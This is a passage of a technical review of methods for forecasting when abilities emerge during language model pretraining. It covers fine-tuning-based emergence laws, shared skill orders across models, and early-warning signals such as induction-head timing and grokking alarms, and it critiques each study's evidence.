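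The OpenLLaMA results support this use only if models with equal loss have equal abilities, so that a small model trained long enough to match a larger model's loss would also match its test scores. Even then, the leads in compute would not apply directly, because the 3-billion-parameter model had already trained on more than 300 tokens per parameter. It would probably need much more than 4.3 times the compute to reach the larger model's loss by training for longer, if it could reach it at all.

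Du and colleagues provide the best evidence that models with equal loss have equal ability. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On each of the 12 tests, the three models' scores fell on one curve when plotted against loss. On four of the tests (MMLU, C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Snell and colleagues found the same agreement among the three OpenLLaMA sizes, before and after fine-tuning.

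Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, and these largely fell on common curves too. But the small models all stayed near chance on the four tests with a threshold, so their results can't show whether equal loss predicts when an ability emerges. The researchers found one exception in the published curves of the original LLaMA models. During the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. The researchers suspect Meta had smoothed the curves but could not check.

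The agreement does not hold when the training text changes. OpenLLaMA's second version used different data, so Snell and colleagues compared the two versions by their loss on a common set of web text. The second version began to do better than chance on MMLU at a loss of 2.32, and the first only at 2.23. At losses between those values, only the second version had the ability. The emergence law still predicted this order correctly, because the researchers fitted it to each version separately.

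Du and colleagues cite Tay and colleagues, who found that models with different architectures could have the same loss but perform differently after fine-tuning. This is not a problem within a single run, where the architecture stays fixed.

Even models with the same design can differ by chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten Pythia models at each size, trained with different random seeds. Such models usually have almost the same loss. Only some of the smallest models ever learned a simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, while all ten learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters. In general, models of the same size could gain the same ability at quite different points in training. The study used single prompts, and an average over thousands of test questions would probably vary less. But a developer can't predict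 from loss alone which of two runs will learn a narrow skill first.

A measurement inside the network might forecast an ability before it appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts for 30 small language models that differ only in their random seed. An internal change predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median lead of about 15 percent of the run. Unlike the emergence law, this method forecasts within a single run, but it requires knowing in advance which internal mechanism the ability depends on.

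### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. It may bring out an ability the checkpoint already has but doesn't use when prompted, or it may speed up learning that pretraining would have completed later.

Their own experiments on MMLU had mixed results. Low-rank fine-tuning allows only a simple pattern of change to each weight matrix, yet even the most restricted version moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did. If such a limited change is enough, the checkpoint probably already had most of what it needed. But when the researchers left the weights alone and trained only a short artificial prefix to the prompt, the emergence point hardly moved. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of none made no difference either. If the checkpoint already had the ability, the prompts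 they tried did not bring it out.

Low scores on MMLU seem to be partly due to models' unfamiliarity with the answer format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) fine-tuned older models on questions from other multiple-choice tests. After 64,000 examples, the emergence point on MMLU moved from about 10²² operations of pretraining compute to 6 × 10²⁰, or roughly from the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of its 410-million-parameter model. A linear fit of scores to the logarithm of compute explained 63 percent of the variation before fine-tuning and 95 percent after.

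The fine-tuning questions did not come from MMLU, so they probably did not teach the models most of the facts it tests. Scores also rose more smoothly when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of asking for a letter. When they rewrote two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, to ask for a letter, the jump appeared there too. A model can apparently learn many of the answers before it can reliably match them to the letters A to D.

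This study independently supports the main finding of Snell and colleagues, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw a similar shift on GSM8K across many model families, though they did not use it to forecast when the untuned models would improve. Their results also suggest that the emergence point depends on how much test-like material is in the pretraining data. For the same compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones, and the gap disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task data. If a developer added such material halfway through a run, the ability would therefore emerge sooner than an earlier forecast had predicted.

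Fine-tuning can also raise scores without adding real ability. A model that always gives the most common answer in GSM8K's training data gets 2.6 percent of the test right. Snell and colleagues add a term to their formula to account for such shifts, so that they don't mistake better guessing for the start of a rise in ability.

Some abilities appear after fine-tuning but never in the prompted model during the run. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the training of the one-billion-parameter OLMo. With few-shot prompts, scores on three tests (summarizing news, answering yes-or-no questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another) stayed flat from the first checkpoint to the last. Fine-tuning helped most on tasks like these, where the pretrained model showed no ability. More pretraining also improved the model in ways that became visible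 only after fine-tuning. For such a task, a correct forecast would put the emergence point in the prompted model beyond the end of the run, even though the fine-tuned copies kept improving.

Sun and Dredze also found that fine-tuned copies of early checkpoints did well only when the test used the same format as the fine-tuning data. Copies of later checkpoints could also handle a different format that included instructions. This suggests that early in pretraining, fine-tuning teaches the format as well as the task.

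*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo and Amber models. If longer pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, as the title says, fine-tuned copies of late checkpoints could score worse than their loss suggests, which would distort a fitted emergence law.

Whether an early checkpoint already has the ability matters most for safety. If fine-tuning only brings the ability out, anyone who can fine-tune the checkpoint can already use it, and preparations timed to when prompting elicits it would come too late. Developers also fine-tune their own models in post-training, so an assistant might gain an ability well before the point forecast for the prompted base model. A cautious developer would take it as a warning when a fine-tuned copy first succeeds.

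If fine-tuning creates the ability, the success of a fine-tuned copy shows that the checkpoint can learn the task from examples. The model may still never learn the task in pretraining if the data contain few similar examples. The forecast then depends on the rest of the training data as well as on the loss.

To fine-tune a checkpoint, the developer needs examples of the ability. These are easy to find for school exams, but for a dangerous ability, someone would have to write hundreds of demonstrations of behavior the developer hopes to avoid. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about AI agents, which must combine many skills to finish a job.

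## Using the order in which skills appear as a timetable

Forecasting a single ability with the emergence law requires examples of that ability and dozens of fine-tuning runs. If all models gain their skills in the same order, a developer can make forecasts with fewer resources. The developer tests a checkpoint on a list of skills in that order, finds which ones the model has already learned, and expects it to learn the next ones on the list.

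In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues call this shared order an implicit curriculum. They tested whether different models learn skills in the same order, and whether a model learns simple skills before combinations of them.

### How closely the orders agree

The researchers assembled 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital or working out what a pronoun refers to. The other 38 are composites that chain simple operations together. In one, the model has to put a verb in its "-ing" form and capitalize every letter, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". In another, it has to translate a word into English and spell it backwards, so "hola" becomes "olleh".

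The study tested ten models from the Pythia, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and LLM360 families on these tasks, using about 20 checkpoints of each from the first trillion tokens of training. A skill's emergence point was the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80 percent. Copying a string and easy pronouns came first, followed by changing letter case, then plurals and verb forms, then translation. The harder reasoning tasks and many of the composites came last.

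Across the 45 pairs among the ten models, the rank correlation between the orders in which skills appeared averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. At 0.81, two skills picked at random appear in the same order in both models roughly four times in five.

Correlations were highest between models of similar size. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The lowest correlation was between the smallest model and the largest, which is discouraging for anyone forecasting a model bigger than its predecessors. The training data seemed to matter less. Amber trained mostly on ordinary language and CrystalCoder on a mixture with much more code, yet their correlation was 0.87.

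In 54 of 76 comparisons, the composite skill emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it came before one of them, and in 3 before both. If the order were random, with no ties, each of these outcomes would occur about a third of the time. The three cases where the composite came before both components all involve picking out a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use a single word, so the "simple" skill may be the harder one.

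### What counts as learning a skill

These results depend heavily on the researchers' decision to tie all the skills a model never learned for last place. Two models therefore count as agreeing on order when they fail at the same tasks. If two models both fail to learn the same 40 of 100 tasks, and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.77.

The real lists contain some shared failures of this kind. Twelve composites end with spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. Liu and colleagues give no separate correlation for the skills that both models learned, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81 reflects a shared order. Shared failures may also help explain why models of similar size agree so well. They also make the result on composites look stronger, because a composite that a model never learns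 can't come before its components.

Some tasks are also very short, including three logic tasks with 12 questions each and answers such as "true" or "yes". A model that guesses between two answers has about a 2 percent chance of getting at least 10 of 12 right. Over 20 checkpoints, its chance of passing the 80 percent threshold at least once would be nearly a third if the guesses were independent. When models were required to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row, the average correlation was 0.79, so flukes don't explain the agreement.

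Changing the kind of threshold makes a much larger difference. Under a relative threshold, a model counts as having learned a skill when it reaches some fraction of its own best score on that task. Liu and colleagues compared the definitions on nine of the models, which gave 36 pairs of models.

| Definition of learning a skill | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
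| Accuracy above 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

At a correlation of 0.5, two randomly chosen skills appear in the same order only about two times in three. Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds count weak models as having skills they lack. For example, if a model's best score on a translation task is 10 percent, a threshold of half its best score counts it as having learned to translate at 5 percent. A fixed threshold is more likely to mark when the model can actually do the task.

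Shared failures are another possible explanation. Under a relative threshold, a model counts as having learned every task on which it ever scores above zero, so the large group of skills tied for last place mostly disappears. The remaining correlation of about 0.5 may be closer to the agreement on order alone, though the weak models' spurious successes also lower it.

A forecaster can't use the relative definition during a run, because a model's best score isn't known until the run ends. Even then, one unusual checkpoint can distort the result. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes a rule that dated a skill by when it reached half of the run's maximum score, and the rule failed when a single late checkpoint scored unusually high. A fixed threshold doesn't depend on the best score, but the forecaster then has to predict whether the model will ever reach it. A skill's position in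 the shared order isn't enough to predict this, because the run can end before the model learns the skill.

### Why models might share an order

There is some evidence that models follow a common path even in simple word prediction. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Besides transformers, the usual design for language models, they included two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV. They measured how well three cues account for the probability a model gives to a word:

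- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the few words before it;
- how close it is in meaning to its context.

All the models went through the same phases. At first their predictions came to follow word frequency. At the peak of this phase, the three cues together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the models' predictions. Then the influence of frequency fell and that of five-word sequences rose, until both began to level off. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next word may force any model to go through these phases.

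These phases end too early to serve as a timetable for advanced abilities. The largest Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard tests during the last phase, after most of the change in simple word prediction had ended. A forecaster would need a list of the skills that models learn from then on, in order.

The training data may explain why such a list could exist. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes small-scale experiments in which networks learned tasks in order of how much each one helped lower the loss, which depends on how common the task is. Most large collections of web text contain far more plurals than three-step sums, so models trained on them would tend to learn plurals first. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in text. Models learned reasoning-heavy text later than general text, and code latest on average,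 even when all kinds of text were mixed together during training.

On this account, a developer who changes the mix of data could change the order. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports an experiment with 160-million-parameter models trained with Pythia's recipe on different data, some after a warm-up on artificial sequences. After 5,000 steps, none of the models had learned to copy, the earliest skill to appear in Liu and colleagues' study. One model had already learned to identify who receives something in a sentence, which is usually considered harder. The researchers suspect that the change of data delayed copying. Only one model learned the harder skill first, and the two studies may have tested copying differently, but the result shows how a timetable based on past models could fail on a new dataset.

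A model can also skip a stage. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examined how the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 learned to compare things by a numerical property, using nine kinds of comparison, each in two directions. After 9 billion tokens, in 15 of the 18 versions, the model's answers depended mainly on how common the names were. Later they could depend on the order of the items, and finally on the actual values. The phases that appeared largely followed this sequence, but not every phase appeared for every comparison, so a forecaster waiting for the middle phase as a sign that the real skill was near might never see it.

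### Filling in a missing curve

Liu and colleagues also reconstructed the learning curves of composite tasks from those of similar tasks, as the opening section explained. The details of their method show why it can't forecast later learning.

The estimate starts from a *function vector*, a list of numbers that represents how the model carries out a task. To calculate one, the researchers give the model prompts containing solved examples of the task and record its internal activity just before it answers. They keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly and average the activity over them. They then measure the similarity of two tasks, i and j, from the distance between their vectors:

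K(i, j) = exp(−‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and σ controls how quickly the similarity falls as they move apart. The last step is kernel ridge regression, which turns the similarities into weights for combining the other tasks' scores:

estimate at step t = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y(t)

Here y(t) lists the other tasks' scores at step t, K holds the similarities among those tasks, k holds their similarities to the missing task, and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights stable.

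Suppose there are only two other tasks, A and B, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other. The missing task has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.6 to B. If λ is negligible, the formula gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. At a step where the model scores 80 percent on A and 40 percent on B, the estimate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, or 72 percent. The weights are the same at every step, so the estimated curve is a fixed mixture of the other curves. To estimate next month's score on the missing task, a developer would need next month's scores on A and B.

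The function vectors may also come from late in the run. Liu and colleagues don't state which checkpoint they used, but their formula has one vector per task for the entire run. The checkpoint must already answer some prompts correctly, including prompts for the task whose curve is missing, because there would be no correct answers to average before the ability appears.

Their R² values of 0.68 to 0.84 also need careful reading because R² here is a squared correlation. It measures whether two curves have the same shape and is unaffected by any constant gap between them, so an estimate that is 20 points too high at every step can still get an R² of 1. The average absolute error, shown here in percentage points, includes such gaps.

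| Model | R², all other tasks | Error | R², simple tasks only | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.68 | 19.5 | 0.72 | 30.1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.78 | 8.6 | 0.76 | 19.3 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.81 | 13.6 | 0.79 | 19.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.72 | 7.0 | 0.60 | 28.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.77 | 6.8 | 0.69 | 20.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.84 | 9.9 | 0.86 | 24.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.69 | 7.9 | 0.49 | 21.5 |
| Amber 7B | 0.75 | 8.2 | 0.73 | 20.5 |
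| CrystalCoder 7B | 0.68 | 13.3 | 0.57 | 31.5 |

Using only simple tasks, without the other composites, raised the error for every model, by 13.5 points on average. For the largest OLMo 2, the error more than doubled even though R² rose slightly. Predictions from the simple tasks alone had the right shape but the wrong height, perhaps because models become good at the simple tasks well before they can combine them.

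Even the errors based on all tasks, between 6.8 and 19.5 points, are hard to judge because Liu and colleagues don't compare their method with a plain average of the other curves. Such an average might also predict well, since most curves that rise from near zero resemble each other. They also left out the 12 composites whose scores barely changed, so the results don't show whether the method can identify a skill that the model will fail to learn.

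### An order without dates

A developer preparing for a new ability needs to know roughly when it will arrive, which a rank correlation doesn't measure. Timing varies even between models that learn skills in the same order. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but larger models based on GPT-2 entered later than smaller ones. Counting tokens instead of steps did not make the timings agree any better, because the models trained on a smaller web dataset generally reached each phase in fewer steps than Pythia did, and each of their steps covered only a quarter as many tokens.

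Training settings such as the learning rate also affect timing. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe studied how models learn to continue repeated patterns. An internal change came before this ability in all three model families tested. But in small experimental models, halving the learning rate made the gap between the change and the ability 2.27 times as long in steps, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

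A forecaster who uses the order of skills to predict when each will appear has to assume something about how delays build up. In this invented example, a new run has learned its first two skills later than a past run did. The numbers are in billions of training tokens.

| Skill | Past run | New run so far | Forecast if the delay stays at 20 | Forecast if everything takes 1.5 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
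| A | 20 | 30 | – | – |
| B | 40 | 60 | – | – |
| C | 100 | – | 120 | 150 |
| D | 200 | – | 220 | 300 |
| E | 400 | – | 420 | 600 |

Both forecasts match the date when skill B appeared and keep the skills in the same order. But if the run ends at 500 billion tokens, the model will have learned skill E under only one of the two assumptions.

Howe's results favor the proportional assumption, at least for one skill in small models. Across 80 runs, the skill appeared at a median of about 1.19 times the training step of the earlier internal change, even though the slowest run took about three times as long as the fastest. It isn't known whether the same holds between translation and arithmetic, or in a run whose learning rate and data change partway through.

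The times at which past skills emerged are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues put the spacing between their checkpoints at roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart. If two skills emerge between the same two checkpoints, their order can't be determined. The comparison also ends at a trillion tokens, whereas the first stage of training for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 covered about five trillion, so it doesn't show the order in which a model gains skills late in a long run.

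### Testing a timetable on a new run

Liu and colleagues propose using their tasks to monitor whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that fixed the order of skills in advance and used it to forecast a new training run. Two recent studies of other prediction targets show how such a test could work.

Howe's study has the closest aim, since it forecasts when a skill will emerge. Howe fixed and published a forecasting rule, then trained new models to test it. The skill appeared within the predicted range in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. A revised rule, which predicted a ratio instead of a fixed number of steps, succeeded in all 5 runs at a new learning rate. Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill, and no false alarms occurred in these three tests.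 But the study covers only one skill in two-layer networks, so it does not show whether anyone can forecast a sequence of skills in a large model.

The other study, *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026), forecasts a much larger run, but only its loss. The run is the public training of a Marin model with about 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Li and Liu fixed their forecast on August 25, 2026, when the run was 3.84 percent complete, using its first five measurements and four smaller runs. By late September, the run was 14.61 percent complete. The forecast's average error on the 14 new measurements was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the Marin team's own scaling law, which had not used any measurements from the large run. All 14 fell within the forecast's 90 percent range.

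Li and Liu acknowledge that they settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived. They also didn't test whether the smaller runs added anything to the five early measurements. A test of skill order could avoid both problems if the researchers made these choices before the run began:

1. Choose the skills, with enough questions for each that guessing rarely passes the threshold. Set a fixed accuracy threshold and require the model to stay above it for several checkpoints.
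2. Work out the typical order from finished runs, and choose a rule for turning it into dates.
3. At 10 percent of the new run, record which skills the model has learned. For each of the others, publish the expected place in the order, a range of dates, and the probability that the model won't learn it before the run ends.
4. Let the run finish without changing it in response to the forecast.
5. Score the order, the dates and the probabilities separately, counting only skills that the model had not learned at 10 percent.

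Leaving out the early skills makes the test much harder. Part of the 0.81 correlation comes from easy contrasts, such as copying before multistep arithmetic, and by 10 percent of the run the model may have learned the easier skill in many of those pairs. The forecaster then has to order skills of more similar difficulty. The rank correlation should cover only skills that the model eventually learns, so that shared failures don't inflate it. Skills it never learns can be covered by scoring the published probabilities with the Brier score.

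The test also needs a simple baseline. One option is to rank the remaining skills by the checkpoint's current scores, which can be done without any knowledge of past runs. A model with 60 percent accuracy on plurals and 5 percent on translation, for example, will probably master plurals first. If the order from past models doesn't predict better than this ranking, the timetable adds nothing to an ordinary set of test results. For predictions of when each skill will appear, the baseline could be the token count at which the most similar past model learned it.

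The test would need more frequent checkpoints early in training than Liu and colleagues' study used, because about 20 per run would leave only two in the first 10 percent. It would also need several runs, because models that differ only in their random seed can learn the same skill at different times.

Some developers may prefer to use the order to steer training. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes recording the order in which a small model learns skills and replaying it to control a larger model's training data. The aim is to see whether the larger model then learns the same skills with less training. A developer can't tell from a run steered this way whether the order would have appeared by itself, and would have to run the forecasting test on a separate, unsteered model.

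## Warning signs inside the network and in its learning curve

A developer can't use the order in which models usually learn skills to predict when a particular skill will appear, and the test score for that skill may stay flat until just before it does. Some researchers therefore look for precursors, which are measurable changes inside the network or in its learning curve that come before a change in behavior.

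A useful precursor appears early enough for a developer to act on it, and seldom appears in runs where the behavior never changes. The developer also has to be able to measure it without knowing how the finished network solves the task. A signal that depends on that knowledge can help explain a run afterwards, but it can't forecast a new kind of behavior. Researchers nearly always report how early their signal appeared, but they check much less often whether it also appears in runs where the behavior never changes.

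### Predicting when induction heads form

An attention head lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ms Okafor" and later "Ms" again, the head attends to the token after the first "Ms" and makes "Okafor" more probable. This normally takes two layers. A head in an early layer marks each position with the token just before it, and a head in a later layer attends to the position marked with the current token.

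Induction heads form abruptly and early in pretraining, at about the time models get better at using the text in their prompts. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that these heads are mainly responsible for that improvement, though later researchers credit learning from solved examples to other heads, which carry function vectors.

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) asked whether the training setup determines when induction heads form. To detect these heads, they gave each model a random sequence of up to 50 tokens twice in a row. At each repeated token, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed its first occurrence. This test meets the third requirement because it doesn't require knowing what the finished model will be able to do.

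They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size (the number of sequences in each update) from 4 to 512 and the context size (the number of tokens in each sequence) from 4 to 2,048. They also examined published models with up to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference, so their equation leaves it out:

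U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the heads begin to form, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Each update covers B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. The equation implies that the heads emerge after about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens, which is less than 0.3 percent of the run. With twice the batch size, they would have emerged after about 23 percent fewer updates but 55 percent more tokens.

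The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across setups ranging from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update. Repeating six of the setups with two more random seeds gave similar results. Over such a wide range, though, a correlation can be high even if some predictions are far off, so it doesn't show how large the error is likely to be for a new setup.

The text also matters, but it mainly affects whether the heads form and how strong they become. Aoyama and colleagues selected training text to vary the share that contained repeated pairs of tokens. Less repetition made the heads weaker without significantly changing when they began to form. No heads formed at the lowest level of repetition, or with a context of 16 tokens or fewer. In experiments with generated text, the outcome depended mostly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token of a pair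 predicted the second.

This forecast uses only the setup, so a developer can make it before the run begins. However, it can't account for anything unusual that happens during the run. Howe's forecasts of when a model learns to continue repeated patterns do use the run, since they are based on an internal change that comes before the skill.

In a long pretraining run, induction heads form so early that knowing when they formed has little practical value by itself. OLMo's first checkpoint after the start, at 4 billion tokens, probably comes too late to show them forming. Earlier formation isn't a sign of a better model either, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the final loss did not consistently rise or fall with the time of formation.

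### Delaying a precursor on purpose

An internal change can come before a behavior without causing it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) tested for a causal link in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. During a brief window in pretraining, some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at the same time, and the model did better on grammar tests afterwards.

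The researchers then trained the model again with a penalty that discouraged this attention pattern. Without the pattern, the model did not develop normal grammatical ability, which is good evidence that the ability depends on it. But when they suppressed the pattern only briefly and then let it form, the finished model was better than one trained without the penalty. A developer who saw the pattern form late might therefore wrongly forecast a worse model.

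### Forecasting generalization that comes late

Grokking is generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers below 97 and gives the remainder after dividing by 97. Researchers train a small transformer on some of the possible sums and test it on the rest. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a run in which training accuracy was close to perfect within 300 steps, but accuracy on the unseen sums took about 7,000 steps to catch up. During such a delay, the accuracy curves look much like those of a run that will never generalize.

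*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes two measures that show continuous progress before the jump. The researchers first worked out the algorithm that a trained network uses for modular addition by analyzing its internals. They then derived the measures from that algorithm, which let them track how close a network was to it at any training step. The measures would work for another network learning the same algorithm, but not for an ability whose mechanism nobody has yet worked out.

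Notsawo and colleagues used only the training loss. They noticed that it often oscillated early in runs that later generalized. To measure this, they filtered out the slow trend in the loss over the first 400 steps and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves of different frequencies. They then added up the energy of the waves:

energy = ∫ |F(ω)|² dω

F(ω) is the strength of the wave with frequency ω. The more a curve swings up and down, the more energy it has.

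They calculated this for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update). A map of the early energy resembled a map of test accuracy at step 10,000, so the signal was available with 96 percent of the run remaining. However, the resemblance doesn't show how often a prediction would be wrong, and high learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing generalization. Both maps vary with the same two settings, so a developer might predict just as well from the settings alone. A stricter test would compare runs with identical settings, some of which generalize and some don't.

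Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how the network arranges its inputs internally. In modular addition, all the sums with the same answer form a class. ILDR, the inter/intra-class distance ratio, compares the distances between classes with the spread inside them:

ILDR = average squared distance between class centers / average squared distance of inputs from their own class center

While the network is only memorizing, the ratio is low because unseen sums with the same answer are scattered. The ratio rises as these sums gather into clusters, which can happen before the output layer makes full use of them. Golwala's alarm goes off when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. The table shows one run for each task and how long before grokking the alarm went off, as a share of the steps the run took to grok.

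| Task | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 4,000 | 4,400 | 9% |
| Modular multiplication | 3,500 | 3,900 | 10% |
| Modular division | 6,200 | 9,100 | 32% |
| Combining permutations of five items | 5,400 | 20,200 | 73% |

Over eight random seeds of modular multiplication, the alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps before grokking, with an average of 950.

For the arithmetic tasks, these runs trained on 30 percent of the possible inputs. With 40 percent, multiplication grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50 percent, the alarm and grokking both came at step 3,100. Golwala explains that with more data the clusters and the accuracy improve almost together. But the rule takes its baseline at step 3,000 and checks the ratio every 100 steps, so it could not have given a warning before grokking in either run.

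The alarm is also a poor predictor of when grokking will happen. In another five runs, accuracy on unseen inputs 200 steps after the alarm ranged from 7 to 99 percent. A much simpler signal, a drop in the overall size of the weights, usually came after grokking, but in the permutation run it came 62 percent ahead of grokking, a lead nearly as large as ILDR's. ILDR also needs correctly labeled examples that the network hasn't trained on, which a developer has for modular arithmetic but not for an ability that nobody expects.

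### Alarms in runs that never grok

Every network in Golwala's experiments grokked unless the experimenter slowed its training after the alarm. The experiments therefore can't show how often ILDR raises a false alarm, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, measured false alarms. At each step they recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. They fitted a simple linear model of how the spread of those probabilities changed over short stretches of training. A poor fit suggests that the network is reorganizing. The alarm they chose goes off when the fit's error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive stretches.

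They tried it on 17 new runs, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not, and also reported a looser and a stricter rule.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times the baseline, once | 5 | 11 | 31% |
| Error above 10 times, twice in a row | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Error above 20 times, once | 2 | 3 | 40% |

These runs had a 29 percent chance of grokking before any alarm, and an alarm from the chosen rule raised that only to 40 percent. If one run in 20 grokked, and the rule's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 8 percent of its alarms would be correct. Correct alarms came a median of 1,068 steps before grokking, but with so few runs the plausible range is 142 to 2,426 steps. On a different set of random seeds, the rule rarely raised an alarm and caught no grokking runs.

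Wang and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.93 for ranking these runs by their alarm scores. In another comparison of 22 runs, ranking by the highest error each run reached gave an AUC of 0.41, worse than guessing, while ranking by the overall size of the weights gave 0.98. They conclude that the size of the weights better identifies which runs grok, and they recommend their own measurement for locating the period when a network is changing.

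Another alarm comes from Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. Xu copies the network, updates one copy on batch A and then batch B, and updates the other in the opposite order. The signal is the distance between the two sets of weights that result:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

The θs are the final weights, and the denominator is the product of the sizes of the two updates. If the loss surface is flat, the order of the two updates makes no difference and D is zero. A large D means the surface is strongly curved. The alarm goes off when D exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

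At the standard learning rate, this warning sign appeared in all 12 grokking runs, between 600 and 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 percent. At the lowest rate, it appeared within the first 5 percent of the steps before grokking.

Xu also trained networks on two harder formulas, on which they never generalized. D still rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value in these runs. It eventually rose more than 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but the two groups overlap early in training, so D can't be used at that stage to tell which runs will grok. Xu therefore treats the rise as necessary for grokking but not sufficient.

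*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) extends the method to two more artificial tasks, translating simple commands into actions and tracking how deeply parentheses are nested. The paper reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that none of the controls grokked, not that none of them set off the alarm. On the commands task, one of the 12 grokking runs never set it off.

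Xu also fits a power law to the length of the warning. For the commands task it is

lead = 0.149 × (step of grokking)^1.18

This fits well, with an R² of 0.99, but a forecaster can't use it directly because it requires the grokking step, which is what the forecaster is trying to predict. The fit is also good partly because Xu calculates the lead by subtracting the alarm step from the grokking step, so when the alarm comes early, the lead nearly equals the grokking step. In the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, the formula gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, longer than the run took to grok. Two other runs on this task had the same learning rate and set off the alarm at the same step, 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

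A more direct measurement of curvature has the same weakness. Xu (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*. The most negative curvature was about −63 with strong weight decay and −17 with weak weight decay, and both groups grokked. Without weight decay it was about −50, but those networks never grokked, so no single cutoff could separate the networks that grokked from those that didn't.

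The internal change Howe describes comes closer than any of these warning signs to meeting all three requirements, though only for one skill in small networks. Grokking researchers could use the same design by fixing a rule in advance and testing it on new runs, including some that can't grok.

### Measurements that have not settled

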